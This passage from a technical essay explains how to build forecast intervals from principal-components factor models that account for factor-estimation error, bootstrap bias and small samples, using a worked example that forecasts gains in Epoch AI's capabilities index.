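Omitting both terms from the interval for the outcome does no harm in the limit, whatever the ratio of series to periods, because the terms shrink while the shock's variance doesn't.

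In a 2005 working-paper version, Bai and Ng also proved that the formula still holds if the factors are random walks. Principal components then needs a different scaling, but the scaling cancels out of the variance, so the forecaster gets the same interval without deciding whether the factors are stationary. However, the proof still requires the idiosyncratic errors to be free of lasting trends, and it rules out past values of the target as predictors. The first requirement fails when 40 unrelated series all rise, so a forecaster who skipped differencing would get a misleadingly narrow interval around a forecast based on a spurious factor.

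### Three estimates of the factor's variance

The coefficient variance comes from ordinary regression output. For the factor variance, Bai and Ng use

$$\widehat{\mathrm{Avar}}(\hat F_T) = \hat V^{-1}\,\hat\Gamma\,\hat V^{-1}$$

where $\hat V$ contains the largest eigenvalues, already available from extracting the factors, and $\hat\Gamma$ measures the noise that remains after weighting the series by their loadings. They offer three ways to estimate $\hat\Gamma$ from the residuals $\hat e_{it}$, which estimate the idiosyncratic errors.

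If the idiosyncratic errors are uncorrelated across series and all have the same variance, the forecaster can pool every residual in the panel:

$$\hat\Gamma = \hat\sigma^2_e\,\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\hat\lambda_i\hat\lambda_i'$$

This estimate is the most stable of the three because it is a single number estimated from the example panel's 800 residuals. Bai and Ng divide the residuals' sum of squares by 800. *Measuring the uncertainty of Principal Components in Dynamic Factor Models* (de Vicente and Ruiz, 2016) gives a divisor of 741, because fitting one factor uses up 59 degrees of freedom. The smaller divisor raises the estimated variance by 8%.

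If the errors are uncorrelated but some series are noisier than others, or some quarters noisier than others, each series should contribute its own squared residual from the latest quarter:

$$\hat\Gamma_T = \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\hat e_{iT}^{\,2}\,\hat\lambda_i\hat\lambda_i'$$

This usefully widens the interval in quarters when the series diverge more than usual. But it uses 40 residuals instead of 800, so even with normal errors the estimate will typically be off by about 22%.

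If the errors are correlated across series, the forecaster also needs the products of different series' residuals, averaged over time:

$$\hat\Gamma = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\hat\lambda_i\hat\lambda_j'\,\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\hat e_{it}\hat e_{jt}$$

This version assumes that the correlations are stable over time. It also uses only $n$ of the $N$ series, because $\hat\Gamma$ would be exactly zero if the double sum included every series, however noisy the panel. This is because, with principal components, the residuals in each quarter, weighted by their loadings, sum to zero.

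Bai and Ng's rule sets $n$ to the smaller of $\sqrt N$ and $\sqrt T$, which allows only four of the 40 series in the example panel. Four series from different blocks would show no correlation, while four from the coding block would make every series in the panel look as closely related as the coding benchmarks are.

*Robust Inference for Diffusion-Index Forecasts with Cross-Sectionally Dependent Data* (Kim, 2021) measured how much this choice matters. In one simulation with 150 series, 200 periods and strongly correlated errors, intervals that ignored the correlation covered the conditional mean 70% of the time. Choosing groups of neighbouring series, whose errors were correlated by design, raised coverage to 90%, while choosing series at random gave 69%. Kim's alternative keeps all the series but gives less weight to pairs whose residuals are weakly correlated. It reached 89% and doesn't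 require knowing in advance which series belong together.

In *Dealing with idiosyncratic cross-correlation when constructing confidence regions for PC factors*, Fresoli, Poncela and Ruiz (2024) instead keep a covariance between two series only if it is large compared with its own sampling noise. They also point out that ignoring correlation can make the interval too wide as well as too narrow. It will be too wide if two series respond to the factor in the same direction but their errors tend to have opposite signs, because the errors then partly cancel.

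When the correlations in a panel are weak, Bai and Ng think it can be better to assume there are none. Forty series have 780 pairs, and a forecaster can't estimate 780 correlations well from 20 quarters of data. Assuming no correlations is a sensible default only after checking for obvious groups, such as the coding benchmarks in an AI panel.

### What the simulations tested

Bai and Ng tested their intervals on simulated panels with 50 to 200 series, 50 to 400 periods, two factors and a horizon of four periods. In half of the designs, the idiosyncratic errors were independent across series. In the other half, the errors of neighbouring series had a correlation of about 0.5, and the correlation was weaker between series further apart.

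In every design, the 95% intervals for the outcome contained it 93% to 96% of the time, whichever variance estimate they used. The intervals for the conditional mean did much worse when the errors were correlated. These are some of the results for the design with correlated errors of unequal variance.

| Series | Periods | Pooled variance, no correlation | Separate variances, no correlation | Correlation allowed | Factors known |
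|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 82% | 80% | 85% | 91% |
| 50 | 200 | 65% | 63% | 69% | 95% |
| 200 | 50 | 86% | 85% | 91% | 89% |
| 200 | 200 | 85% | 83% | 93% | 94% |

The worst result, 63%, comes from a panel with 200 periods, compared with 50 in the panel above it. The extra periods make the coefficients more precise but barely improve the factor estimate. Factor error then makes up most of the total error, so an interval that understates it misses more often. Even the estimate that allows for correlation reaches only 69% on this panel, because it uses just seven series.

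Bai and Ng computed the table's last column with the true factors, so there was no factor error and the intervals rightly had no term for it. The table has no results for intervals that omit the term when the factors are estimated, so the good results in the last column are not evidence that the term is unnecessary.

The variance formula gives a rough idea of what such a test would find. In Kim's design with independent errors, 100 series and 200 periods, the shock has a variance of 1, the coefficient part averages about 0.015 and the factor part about 0.034. Without the factor term, a nominal 95% interval for the conditional mean would cover it only about 70% of the time. Kim's simulated intervals, which include the term, covered it 94% of the time. An interval for the outcome would still cover it between 94% and 95% of the time without the term, because the factor part is so small compared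 with the shock variance.

Kim also compared intervals on real data, forecasting monthly growth in the US unemployment rate from 131 series. Allowing for correlated errors made the interval for the conditional mean 9.3% wider on average from 1989 to 2007. It is hard to say whether the wider intervals were more accurate, because nobody observes the conditional mean.

In the working-paper version, Bai and Ng also tested the effect of choosing the wrong number of factors. When they kept one factor although there were two, coverage for the conditional mean fell to between 34% and 57%, but coverage for the outcome stayed between 90% and 96%. The missing factor ends up in the regression residuals, which raises the estimated shock variance and widens the outcome interval by about the right amount. This helps with AI, where the rules for choosing the number of factors disagree, but only while the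 missing factor varies about as much as it did in the past.

None of these simulations resembles a panel with 20 quarters. The smallest had 50 periods, and the standard errors weren't corrected for overlapping outcomes. Gonçalves and Perron observe that the simulations also didn't examine intervals for the coefficients.

Other work suggests that the factor's own interval is too narrow when there are few periods. In one of de Vicente and Ruiz's simulations, with 1,000 series, 100 periods and a persistent factor, a nominal 95% interval contained the true factor only 44% of the time. Part of this failure does not affect forecasts. Principal components scales the estimated factor to a standard deviation of 1 in the sample, whereas the true factor's might be 0.8 or 1.2. De Vicente and Ruiz count that mismatch as an error, but in a forecast the regression coefficient cancels it. A more general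 problem is that the formula treats the loadings as known and so ignores the error in estimating them. Maldonado and Ruiz (2021), in *Accurate Confidence Regions for Principal Components Factors*, estimate this error by repeating the extraction on subsamples and add the resulting variance, which brought coverage closer to the intended level. Fresoli and colleagues use the same correction.

### The interval for the example panel

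This calculation adds some invented assumptions to the example panel. The four-quarter rise in the ECI is standardised to a variance of 1, and one factor, with a coefficient of 0.9, explains 81% of that variance. The same factor explains 70% of the variance of every series in the panel, and the idiosyncratic errors are independent. The factor's latest value is 1.73, so its square is about 3. For now, all 20 quarters are treated as usable rows in the regression.

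1. The factor leaves 1 − 0.81 = 0.190 of the target's variance unexplained. This is the variance of the shock.
2. The coefficient part is 0.19 × (1 + 3)/20 = 0.038.
3. Each series has a squared loading of 0.7 and a noise variance of 0.3, so the estimated factor has a variance of 0.3/(40 × 0.7) = 0.0107. Multiplying by 0.9² gives a factor part of 0.0087.

The forecast is 0.9 × 1.73 = 1.56 standard deviations above the average yearly rise. The table gives the distance from the forecast to either end of the 95% interval, in the same units.

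| Errors included | Outcome | Conditional mean |
|---|---|---|
| Shock only | 0.854 | n/a |
| Coefficients added | 0.936 | 0.382 |
| Factor added | 0.954 | 0.423 |

Adding the factor error widens the interval for the outcome by 1.9% and the interval for the conditional mean by 11%. If the errors are normal and the forecaster knows their variances, leaving out the factor error reduces coverage from 95% to 94.6% for the outcome and to 92.3% for the conditional mean.

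The formula gives a standard error of 0.10 for the factor, compared with the 0.3 implied by the round numbers in the introductory example. The error is smaller here because independent errors and a 70% common share make the factor easy to measure. If the common share were 50%, the factor error would widen the interval for the outcome by 4.3% and the interval for the conditional mean by 24%.

The coefficient of 0.9, by contrast, makes factor error look more important than it would with a weaker relationship, because the target depends heavily on the factor and the shock is small. With a coefficient of 0.5 and a shock variance of 0.75, factor error would widen the outcome interval by less than 0.2%. I think the weaker relationship is more plausible for AI, because one company's decision to delay a release can substantially change the measured rise in a year.

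### Allowing for so few quarters

The multiplier of 1.96 is based on a known shock variance. The forecaster has to estimate that variance from the regression residuals, which have only 18 degrees of freedom (20 rows minus two coefficients). The standard remedy is to take the multiplier from Student's $t$ distribution, which has fatter tails than the normal to allow for a variance estimated from few observations. For a 95% interval, the multiplier becomes 2.10, which makes the interval 7% wider. This correction widens the interval for the outcome nearly four times as much as the factor error does.

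If the yearly rise has a standard deviation of 4 ECI points, the interval for the outcome is the forecast plus or minus 3.74 points without factor error and 3.81 points with it. Using the $t$ quantile as well makes it 4.09 points. (The $t$ correction is slightly too large for the factor part, whose variance comes from the panel's residuals, but the factor part is so small that this hardly matters.)

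The $t$ quantile is correct only if the forecaster also divides the sum of squared residuals by 18. Bai and Ng's formula divides by the number of periods, which makes no difference in large samples. With 20 rows, dividing by 20 understates the variance by 10% on average and makes the interval about 5% too narrow. A forecaster who divides by 20 and also uses 1.96 will get about 92% coverage instead of 95%.

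The actual regression needs a wider interval, because a four-quarter horizon leaves 16 rows and their errors overlap. With 14 degrees of freedom the $t$ quantile is 2.14, which would widen the interval by 9% even if the errors were independent. The overlap doesn't change the conditional mean, since all the shared shocks fall after the forecast date. But if the factor keeps half its value each quarter, the coefficient part rises from 0.038 to about 0.12.

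Overlapping errors also make the residuals too small, because the fitted constant absorbs much of the slow movement the errors share. On average, the 16 squared residuals will add up to only about 10 or 11 times the true shock variance, so dividing by 20, as the formula does, would give roughly half the true value. Bai and Ng describe the extension to correlated errors as straightforward, which is fair for the long samples they had in mind. *Bootstrap inference in regressions with estimated factors and serial correlation* (Djogbenou, Gonçalves and Perron, 2015) develops bootstrap methods for horizons longer than one period.

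Even with the true shock variance and a multiplier of 1.96, having 16 overlapping rows instead of 20 independent ones widens the outcome interval by 16%. Adding the factor error then widens that interval by only 1.4%.

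## When factor error should widen the interval

Bai and Ng give grounds for three policies on the term for factor-estimation error. A forecaster could add it to every interval, because their formulas hold whatever the ratio of series to periods. She could leave it out when the panel has many more series than periods, because the factors are then estimated almost exactly. Or she could leave it out whenever the interval is for the outcome, because the future shock is much larger than the factor error. But the residuals of the forecast regression already contain some factor error, so adding the term can count the same error twice.

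### How far the simple policies go

Few AI panels could have enough series to justify leaving the factor-error term out of an interval for the conditional mean. In the example panel, which has 40 independent series, the term widens that interval by 11%. Getting the widening below 2% would take about 230 independent series, because the factor part of the variance would have to be less than 4% of the coefficient part. With 40 quarters of history instead of 20, the coefficient part would be smaller, so the panel would need about 450 series.

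In the example, leaving the factor-error term out of an interval for the outcome lowers coverage much less, from 95% to 94.6%. That figure assumes that all 40 series have independent errors and have reported for the latest quarter, and an AI panel will usually meet neither condition.

Always adding the term avoids these risks. Its cost depends on how the forecaster estimated the variance of the future shock.

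### What the residuals already contain

In the proof of their first theorem, Bai and Ng rewrite the forecast equation in terms of the estimated factor. With one factor, on the same scale as its estimate, it becomes

$$y_{t+h} = \alpha \hat F_t + \beta' W_t + \big[\varepsilon_{t+h} + \alpha(F_t - \hat F_t)\big]$$

The bracket is the error in the regression the forecaster runs. It contains the future shock and the coefficient times the error in that quarter's factor. The residuals estimate the whole bracket, so their variance is larger than the shock's.

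The theory of regression with mismeasured predictors gives the size of the difference. Suppose the true factor has a variance of 1 and the estimate adds independent noise with variance $\omega$. Leaving out the observed variables, the regression's slope and residual variance in a long sample are

$$\text{slope} = \frac{\alpha}{1+\omega}, \qquad s^2 = \sigma^2_\varepsilon + \alpha^2\,\frac{\omega}{1+\omega}$$

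In the example, $\omega$ is 0.0107. The slope is therefore 0.890 instead of 0.9, and the expected residual variance is about 0.1986 instead of 0.19.

The lower slope understates the factor's true effect, but it is the right slope for forecasting because the forecaster will multiply it by another noisy estimate of the factor. If the latest estimate is as noisy as the past ones, a slope of 0.890 gives smaller forecast errors on average than 0.9 would, and the variance of those errors, excluding error in the coefficients, is 0.1986. This variance already includes the effect of factor error, so the interval needs no separate term for it.

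With the coefficient part included, the variance for the outcome is 0.1986 × (1 + 4/20) = 0.238, so the interval is the forecast plus or minus 0.957 standard deviations. This is almost the same as the 0.954 in the base example, which started from the true shock variance and added the factor term. Using the residual variance and also adding the factor term gives 0.974, which makes the interval 1.8% too wide.

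This is consistent with Bai and Ng's theory. Their forecast-error variance adds the factor term to the true variance of the shock, which is correct. The double counting arises when they estimate the shock variance with the average squared residual, which already includes factor error. They justify this estimate by showing that it converges to the true variance as the panel grows. In the limit, the factor error in the residuals and the factor term both disappear. With 40 series, though, each is still about 0.009.

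Their simulations are also too coarse to reveal the problem. With 50 series, independent errors and a shock variance of 1, counting the factor error twice would raise coverage of the outcome from 95% to about 95.7%. Their table rounds coverage to the nearest percent and shows values between 94% and 96% for panels with 50 series and independent errors.

With 20 quarters, the formula divides by 20 instead of 18, which lowers the variance by about 0.020. The double counting adds less than half that, so the interval will probably still be too narrow.

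The residual variance also accounts for any relationship between the factor error and the shock, provided that this relationship was as strong in the past as it is now.

None of this helps with the interval for the conditional mean. That interval leaves out the shock, so it includes only the small fraction of the residual variance that enters through the coefficient part. The forecaster has to add the latest factor's full error as a separate term.

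For the outcome, what the forecaster should add is the difference between the latest factor's error and the typical past one:

$$\text{variance for the outcome} = s^2 + \text{coefficient part} + \alpha^2(\omega_T - \bar\omega)$$

Here $\omega_T$ is the variance of the error in the latest factor value, and $\bar\omega$ is the average of that variance over the quarters in the regression. The last term can be negative. For example, if the panel had only ten series in the first half of the sample and 40 since, an interval based on the residuals would be about 3% too wide, which is small enough to ignore. The effect can be much larger when the factor is estimated much less precisely in the latest quarter than in the past.

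### Correlated errors and the effective number of series

The effective number of series is the number of independent series that would measure the factor as well as the correlated ones in the panel. If all series have the same loading and noise, and the errors have a correlation of $\rho$ within blocks of $n$ series and zero between blocks, then

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

With a correlation of 0.5 inside the example's five blocks of eight, the denominator is 1 + 7 × 0.5 = 4.5. The variance of the factor error is therefore 4.5 times what it would be without the correlation, and the 40 series carry about as much information as nine independent ones. If the shock variance is known to be 0.19, the full factor term now widens the interval for the outcome by 8% and the interval for the conditional mean by 42%.

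Adding more series of the same kinds will hardly improve the estimate of the factor. Ten times as many series in the same five blocks would raise the effective number only from 8.9 to 9.9, and it can never exceed 10. A panel like this can therefore have far more series than periods and still measure the factor badly. Bai and Ng's theory excludes this case by assuming that the sum of a typical series' correlations with all the others stays bounded as the panel grows. Forecasters who want to use their condition on the ratio of periods to series should therefore use the effective number of series instead of the actual number. This changes the ratio for the example panel from 0.5 to 2.25.

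The same kind of calculation matches Bai and Ng's simulations reasonably well. In their design with correlated errors of equal variance, the correlation between neighbouring series makes the factor's error variance about 2.7 times as large, so 100 series estimate the factor about as precisely as 37 uncorrelated ones would. With 400 periods and a shock variance of 1, an interval that ignores the correlation should cover the conditional mean about 79% of the time. In the simulation, the interval that pooled all the residuals covered it 80% of the time. The approximation is worse for 50 series and 200 periods, where it also gives 79% but the simulated coverage was 73%.

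Twenty quarters are too few to estimate 780 correlations, but they are enough to estimate one average correlation within blocks. The forecaster averages each block's residuals in each quarter and compares the variance of these averages with the variance that independent errors would produce. This comparison needs a correction because the estimated factor absorbs any error the five blocks share in a given quarter, which removes about a fifth of the variance of the block averages. After the correction, an estimate of the 4.5 ratio would typically be off by about 0.7, which puts the effective number between roughly 8 and 11.

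Some evidence suggests that AI benchmarks form such blocks. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), which rebuilds Epoch AI's model with more than one dimension, finds separate axes for fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities, and older question-answering tests. With a single factor, most of those differences would end up in the idiosyncratic errors, which would tend to be correlated across benchmarks on the same axis. But the axes describe differences between models, so the correlation between quarterly gains could be stronger or weaker.

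Correlated errors don't by themselves justify a wider outcome interval if the forecaster uses regression residuals. If the blocks have always been correlated, past factor values were as noisy as the latest one, and the expected residual variance is 0.227 instead of 0.19. Adding the factor term to this variance would make the interval 7% too wide. The 8% figure applies to a forecaster who takes the shock variance from another source, such as a judgement about how unpredictable AI releases are. The 42% figure for the conditional mean applies in either case.

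### When the latest quarter is incomplete

Suppose only six of the 40 series are available when the forecaster needs a forecast, and all the errors are independent. The variance of the latest factor's error is then 0.3/(6 × 0.7) = 0.071, nearly seven times its usual size. Adding the full factor-error term widens the outcome interval by 12%. The residuals already include the usual error but not the excess, so a forecaster who bases the interval on them should widen it by about 10%.

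It also matters which six series arrive first. If they are all coding benchmarks, with a correlation of 0.5 between their errors, they provide less information than two independent series. The table compares the cases, and its last three columns give the extra width from either the full term or the part of it that the residuals don't cover. The calculations assume that the 20 quarters are independent and the variances are known.

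| Series available for the latest quarter | Factor part of the variance | Outcome, full term | Outcome, part not in residuals | Conditional mean, full term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 40, independent errors | 0.009 | 2% | 0% | 11% |
| All 40, correlation of 0.5 within blocks | 0.039 | 8% | 0% | 42% |
| 6, independent errors | 0.058 | 12% | 10% | 59% |
| 6 from one block, correlation of 0.5 | 0.203 | 37% | 26% | 152% |

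In the bottom row, an outcome interval based on the residuals alone would have about 88% coverage instead of 95%, because the shock is no longer large enough to make the factor error negligible. The interval for the conditional mean becomes two and a half times as wide, so six coding scores provide very little evidence about whether the underlying pace of progress has changed.

These figures use the example's strong relationship between the factor and the target. Factor error matters less when the factor is a weaker predictor. With the weaker relationship (a coefficient of 0.5 and a shock variance of 0.75), the full term for six coding benchmarks widens the outcome interval by only 3% and the interval for the conditional mean by 19%.

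A sparse quarter also affects the centre of the interval. A high reading from six series is more likely to be partly luck than one from 40, so the forecast should be closer to the average. The slope of 0.890 suits an estimate from 40 independent series. For six, the right slope is 0.9/1.071 = 0.84. If the latest factor value is 1.73, the forecast drops from 1.54 to 1.45 standard deviations above the average yearly rise. This drop is about a third of an ECI point if the yearly rise has a standard deviation of 4 points.

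The forecaster can get both the slope and the interval width right by re-estimating every past factor value from only the six series that have now reported, then running the regression on those values. The past estimates are then as noisy as the latest one, so the residual variance rises to about 0.244 and needs no extra term for factor error. This method doesn't require a formula for the factor's error, and it works just as well if the six series' errors are correlated. But if the six series have only a short history, it leaves even fewer rows for the regression.

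It is better to use the incomplete quarter than to discard it and rely on the last complete one. If the factor keeps half its value each quarter, even an exact value for the previous quarter leaves 75% of the current factor's variance unexplained. Estimating the current factor from six independent series leaves an error of 7% of its variance, and estimating it from six coding benchmarks leaves 25%.

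### How uncertain the ECI scores are

The ECI is also an estimated factor, although its rows are models rather than quarters, so its published intervals show how large factor-estimation error is in real AI data. Epoch AI gives 90% intervals of 132.97 to 138.02 for o1-mini and 140.92 to 143.72 for o1, with half-widths of 2.5 and 1.4 points. At the frontier's recent pace of 14 points a year, those half-widths equal about two months and just over one month of progress.

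The latest leaders tend to have wider intervals. Claude Fable 5, the top model in the same data, has an interval from 159.33 to 165.76, or nearly three months either way. This is partly because of how Epoch AI fixes the scale. According to its methodology, the two models that anchor the scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, have no uncertainty, and the interval for any other model describes its position relative to them. GPT-5.1 scores 149.6, very close to GPT-5, and its interval is only 2.3 points wide.

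There is also less data on newer models. An earlier set of results in Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives Gemini 3 Pro an interval from 151.54 to 158.38. By September 2026, the interval had narrowed to between 151.28 and 155.05. If both are 90% intervals, the error variance was 3.3 times as large in the earlier data. If the latest factor's error variance were likewise 3.3 times that of past factors, the outcome interval in the base example would need to be about 4% wider.

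This affects most forecasts made with revised data. The regression uses past values revised after months of further testing, while the latest value rests only on the scores reported so far. The residuals will therefore understate the forecast error, unless the forecaster has saved copies of the data from each past date.

Saturated benchmarks can make the newest models harder to measure too. *A benchmark is a sensor* estimates how precisely a single score determines a model's ECI. A score of 50% on the private version of FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, gives an ECI of 161.6, plus or minus 0.75 points. A score of 95% gives 176, plus or minus 4 points. These figures depend on a very simplified model, but it is hard to dispute that the error grows near 100%, where a wide range of capabilities produces nearly the same score.

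### Double counting in the ECI trend

The ECI data also show how a forecaster can count measurement error twice by adding it to residuals that already contain it. Thirteen models in succession have led the reasoning-model frontier since September 2024. Their scores have a standard deviation of about 1.2 points around the straight line that Epoch AI fits through them. The published intervals imply a typical standard error of about 1.5 points for the individual scores, which is more than the total scatter around the line.

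With only 13 models, chance could account for some of this, but a more likely explanation is that the models share much of their error. For example, if the benchmarks stretch the scale too much above 150, every recent leader scores too high, and the line becomes steeper without more scatter around it. Either way, a forecaster who combined the 1.2 and the 1.5 as if they were independent would get 1.9 points, about 60% more than the scatter in the data.

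Epoch AI's 90% interval for the next leading model may include some double counting of this sort. Epoch AI recalculated the index from resampled data to produce 500 bootstrap samples, refitted the trend in each, and then added the scatter around each refitted line. This handles the shared error properly, because a whole set of scores moves together in each sample. But resampling adds new error to scores that already had some, so the scatter is probably larger in the bootstrap samples than in the original index. On 7 August 2025, near the middle of the period, the interval was 6.1 points wide, compared with about 4.3 for an ordinary regression interval based on the original scatter.

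### The Bayesian version of the index

In November 2026, Epoch AI changed how it calculates the ECI and its intervals. The earlier version found the single set of capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fitted the scores, and used the bootstrap samples to measure uncertainty. The new version is Bayesian. It starts with a wide range of possible values for every quantity, then uses the scores to calculate how probable each combination is. According to the Epoch AI methodology, a model's ECI is now the mean of its distribution, and its 90% interval runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile.

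The new version also estimates a separate noise level for each benchmark, so scores from noisier benchmarks count for less. The modeled noise shrinks as the expected score approaches 0% or 100%. For example, if a benchmark's scores have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points when the expected score is 50%, the modeled standard deviation is 6 points when the expected score is 90%.

Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that scores for models stronger than GPT-4 moved by only about 1 point on average. That is less than a month of progress but more than two-thirds of the 1.4-point half-width for o1, so the choice of method can matter nearly as much as the uncertainty within one method. The o1-mini and o1 intervals given above come from the older version and use data from 1 September 2026.

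The most useful change for a forecaster is that the model produces joint probabilities. Bogaart and colleagues give GPT-6 Astra a 72% probability of being more capable than Claude Opus 5.5 and a 99% probability of being more capable than Claude Fable 5.1. A forecaster can't calculate these probabilities from two separate intervals, because the intervals don't show how much of the error the two AI models share. The same problem arises with a rise over a year, which is the difference between two leaders' scores. With the joint distribution, the forecaster can subtract one leader's score from the other's in every draw and see how much the difference varies.

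In the worked example the ECI is the target, so its error affects the interval differently from error in the factor. When forecasting the score Epoch AI will publish next year, error in that score is part of the outcome, and the residuals already include a typical amount of it. An interval based on those residuals is somewhat too wide for a forecast of the capability behind the score, because it also covers the score's error.

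Error in today's score matters more, because it enters the forecast equation twice. Suppose the current leader's ECI is 2 points too high. The past year's rise is then 2 points too large, and with a coefficient of 0.5 this raises the forecast by 1 point. Unless the next leader's score has the same error, the measured rise over the next year will also be 2 points too small, so the forecast will be 3 points too high. Past errors of this kind will have lowered the estimated coefficient and enlarged the residuals, so the interval already allows for the usual amount of error. It doesn't allow for the extra error when the leader came out last week and has only the minimum of four usable scores.

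### A decision rule

The choice depends on what the interval is for, where the shock variance came from, and how complete the latest data are.

1. **For the conditional mean**, add the full factor term, using the effective number of series that have reported for the latest quarter. Leave it out only if it is less than about 4% of the coefficient part, which would make the interval less than 2% wider.
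2. **For the outcome, with a shock variance from the regression's own residuals**, add nothing if the latest quarter is about as complete as the past ones. Correlation between series doesn't change this if it has been stable.
3. **For the outcome, with an incomplete or very recent latest quarter**, add the difference between the latest factor's error and the usual one, or re-estimate the past factors with the same gaps and use the new residuals.
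4. **For the outcome, with a shock variance from another source**, add the full term, unless that source already allowed for factor error.

A forecaster who can't tell whether the residuals already include the error in the latest factor estimate should add the full term for it. If they do include it and all 40 series have reported, adding the term makes the outcome interval 2% too wide when the series' errors are independent and 7% too wide when they are correlated within blocks. Leaving out a needed term when only six coding benchmarks have reported would raise the share of outcomes outside the interval from 5% to 12%.

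## Bootstrap and Bayesian intervals for small panels

The formulas so far widen the interval but keep it centred on the forecast. When a panel has few series, factor error also biases the regression coefficients, so the interval may need to shift as well. A bootstrap, which repeats the whole estimation on artificial data, can measure both effects. A Bayesian model estimates the factor and the forecast together and handles missing scores.

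### Biased coefficients

Bai and Ng's standard errors for the coefficients treat the factors as known, which is justified if $\sqrt T/N$ goes to zero. Gonçalves and Perron (2011), in *Bootstrapping factor-augmented regression models*, a working paper that a journal published in 2014, let the ratio converge to a constant $c$ instead. They proved that

$$\sqrt T(\hat\delta-\delta)\;\to\;N(-c\,\Delta,\;\Sigma)$$

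Here $\hat\delta$ contains all the estimated coefficients, $\delta$ contains their true values on a matching rotation, and $\Sigma$ is the same variance as when $c$ is zero. Factor error therefore shifts the distribution by $-c\Delta$ without widening it. There is no bias if the factor has no effect on the target, but otherwise its estimated coefficient is biased toward zero. The coefficients on observed variables related to the factor, such as the past year's rise in the ECI, are then biased too, because they include part of the effect that the noisy factor fails to capture.

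With one factor that is unrelated to the observed variables, the bias as a multiple of the standard error is about

$$2\times\frac{\sqrt T}{N}\times\frac{\sigma_e^2}{\lambda^2}\times\frac{\alpha}{\sigma_\varepsilon}$$

The first ratio depends only on the size of the panel. *Bootstrapping Factor Models With Cross Sectional Dependence* (Gonçalves and Perron, 2018) gives its value for four published applications, and the table compares these with AI panels.

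| Panel | $\sqrt T/N$ |
|---|---|
| Example panel, 40 series over 20 quarters | 0.11 |
| Example panel with correlated errors, 8.9 effective series | 0.50 |
| 12 series over 60 months | 0.65 |
| Published: commodity prices | 0.76 |
| Published: nominal bond yields | 1.26 |
| Published: real bond yields | 1.54 |
| Published: stock returns | 1.93 |

If the 12-series panel has the same loadings, noise and strong relationship with the target as the example panel, and its 60 months count as independent observations, the bias is 1.1 standard errors. A nominal 95% interval for the coefficient then covers the true value about 79% of the time. In the example panel, coverage is nearly 95% with independent errors and about 86% with correlated errors.

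A low $\sqrt T/N$ doesn't guarantee a small bias. In Gonçalves and Perron's simulations, the factor explains only about a quarter of a typical series' variance, compared with 70% in the example. These are their results for the factor's coefficient when all errors are independent.

| Series | Periods | Usual interval | Bootstrap interval | Factor known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 71% | 91% | 94% |
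| 50 | 200 | 51% | 91% | 94% |
| 200 | 50 | 88% | 94% | 95% |
| 200 | 200 | 88% | 94% | 94% |

With 50 series, increasing the number of periods from 50 to 200 makes the usual interval much worse. The standard error shrinks but the bias hardly changes, so the interval narrows around the wrong value.

### The two-stage bootstrap

The bootstrap treats the estimates as true, generates new data from them and measures the method's error on those data. It starts from the estimated factors $\hat F_t$, loadings $\hat\lambda_i$ and coefficients, together with the residuals of the panel ($\hat e_{it}$) and of the regression ($\hat\varepsilon_{t+h}$).

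1. Multiply each panel residual by its own random number, with mean 0 and variance 1, to get $e^*_{it}$.
2. Rebuild the panel as $x^*_{it} = \hat\lambda_i'\hat F_t + e^*_{it}$.
3. Extract new factors $\hat F^*_t$ from the rebuilt panel.
4. Multiply the regression residuals by random numbers to get $\varepsilon^*_{t+h}$, and build new outcomes $y^*_{t+h} = \hat\alpha'\hat F_t + \hat\beta'W_t + \varepsilon^*_{t+h}$.
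5. Regress the new outcomes on the new factors and the original $W_t$.
6. Correct the sign and rotation of the new coefficients so that they match the original factors.
7. Make a forecast from the new factors and coefficients. Subtract it from the artificial truth, $\hat\alpha'\hat F_T + \hat\beta'W_T$ plus a newly drawn future shock, and record the difference.
8. Repeat the steps about 1,000 times, and add the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the recorded differences to the original forecast.

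For the conditional mean, leave out the future shock in step 7.

Steps 1 to 3 bring factor error into the artificial data. A bootstrap that skipped them would reproduce the unbiased errors of a forecaster who knew the factors. Step 6 matters only for the coefficients, whose signs can flip from one repetition to the next. If a coefficient is 4 in half of the repetitions and −4 in the other half, its average is zero even though its size never changes.

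Step 8 uses forecast errors because using the forecasts themselves would shift the interval in the wrong direction. Suppose the original forecast is 17 points and 95% of the bootstrap forecasts fall between 13 and 19, with an average of 16. The artificial truth for the conditional mean is 17, so the method tends to forecast 1 point too low. The errors, truth minus forecast, run from −2 to 4, and adding them to the original forecast gives an interval of 15 to 21. Reading the interval directly off the bootstrap forecasts would give 13 to 19 and count the bias twice. Porqueddu's doctoral thesis, *Bootstrap Methods for Dynamic Factor Models*, compares several such constructions and warns that different problems may need different ones.

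### Whether a forecast interval should move

The bias is less serious for a forecast than for a coefficient. About half of it comes from the scale on which Gonçalves and Perron express the true coefficient, and this half cancels when the forecaster multiplies the coefficient by the estimated factor. In the 12-series panel, the remaining half pulls the forecast about 0.05 standard deviations towards the average when the factor is at 1.73. That is 0.2 ECI points if the yearly rise has a standard deviation of 4 points. The interval for the conditional mean would still cover the true value about 94% of the time, compared with only 79% for the coefficient's interval.

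It may also be better not to correct the pull at all, because a forecaster sees only the estimated factor, and the smaller coefficient already allows for the noise in that estimate, as the slope of 0.890 did in the example. Among quarters with the same high estimate, the uncorrected forecast is right on average, provided the factor keeps varying as it did in the past. The bootstrap leads to a correction because it holds the true factor fixed and varies only the noise. When the true factor is far above its average, the forecast tends to be too low, so the correction moves the interval up.

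A forecaster who will be scored on many outcomes should therefore shift the centre of the interval only when the question is about the effect of the factor itself. Porqueddu also found that correcting the bias could be counterproductive for the common component, which is a loading times a factor and so resembles the factor's contribution to a forecast. However, Gonçalves and colleagues report that with relatively few series, their bootstrap gives more accurate forecast intervals even when the shocks are normal, and they attribute the gain to the reduced bias.

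### Too few residuals

Their bootstrap also doesn't assume that future shocks are normal, because the shock in step 7 can be drawn from the residuals. This is attractive for AI, where a single release can produce a jump that would be very unlikely under a normal distribution.

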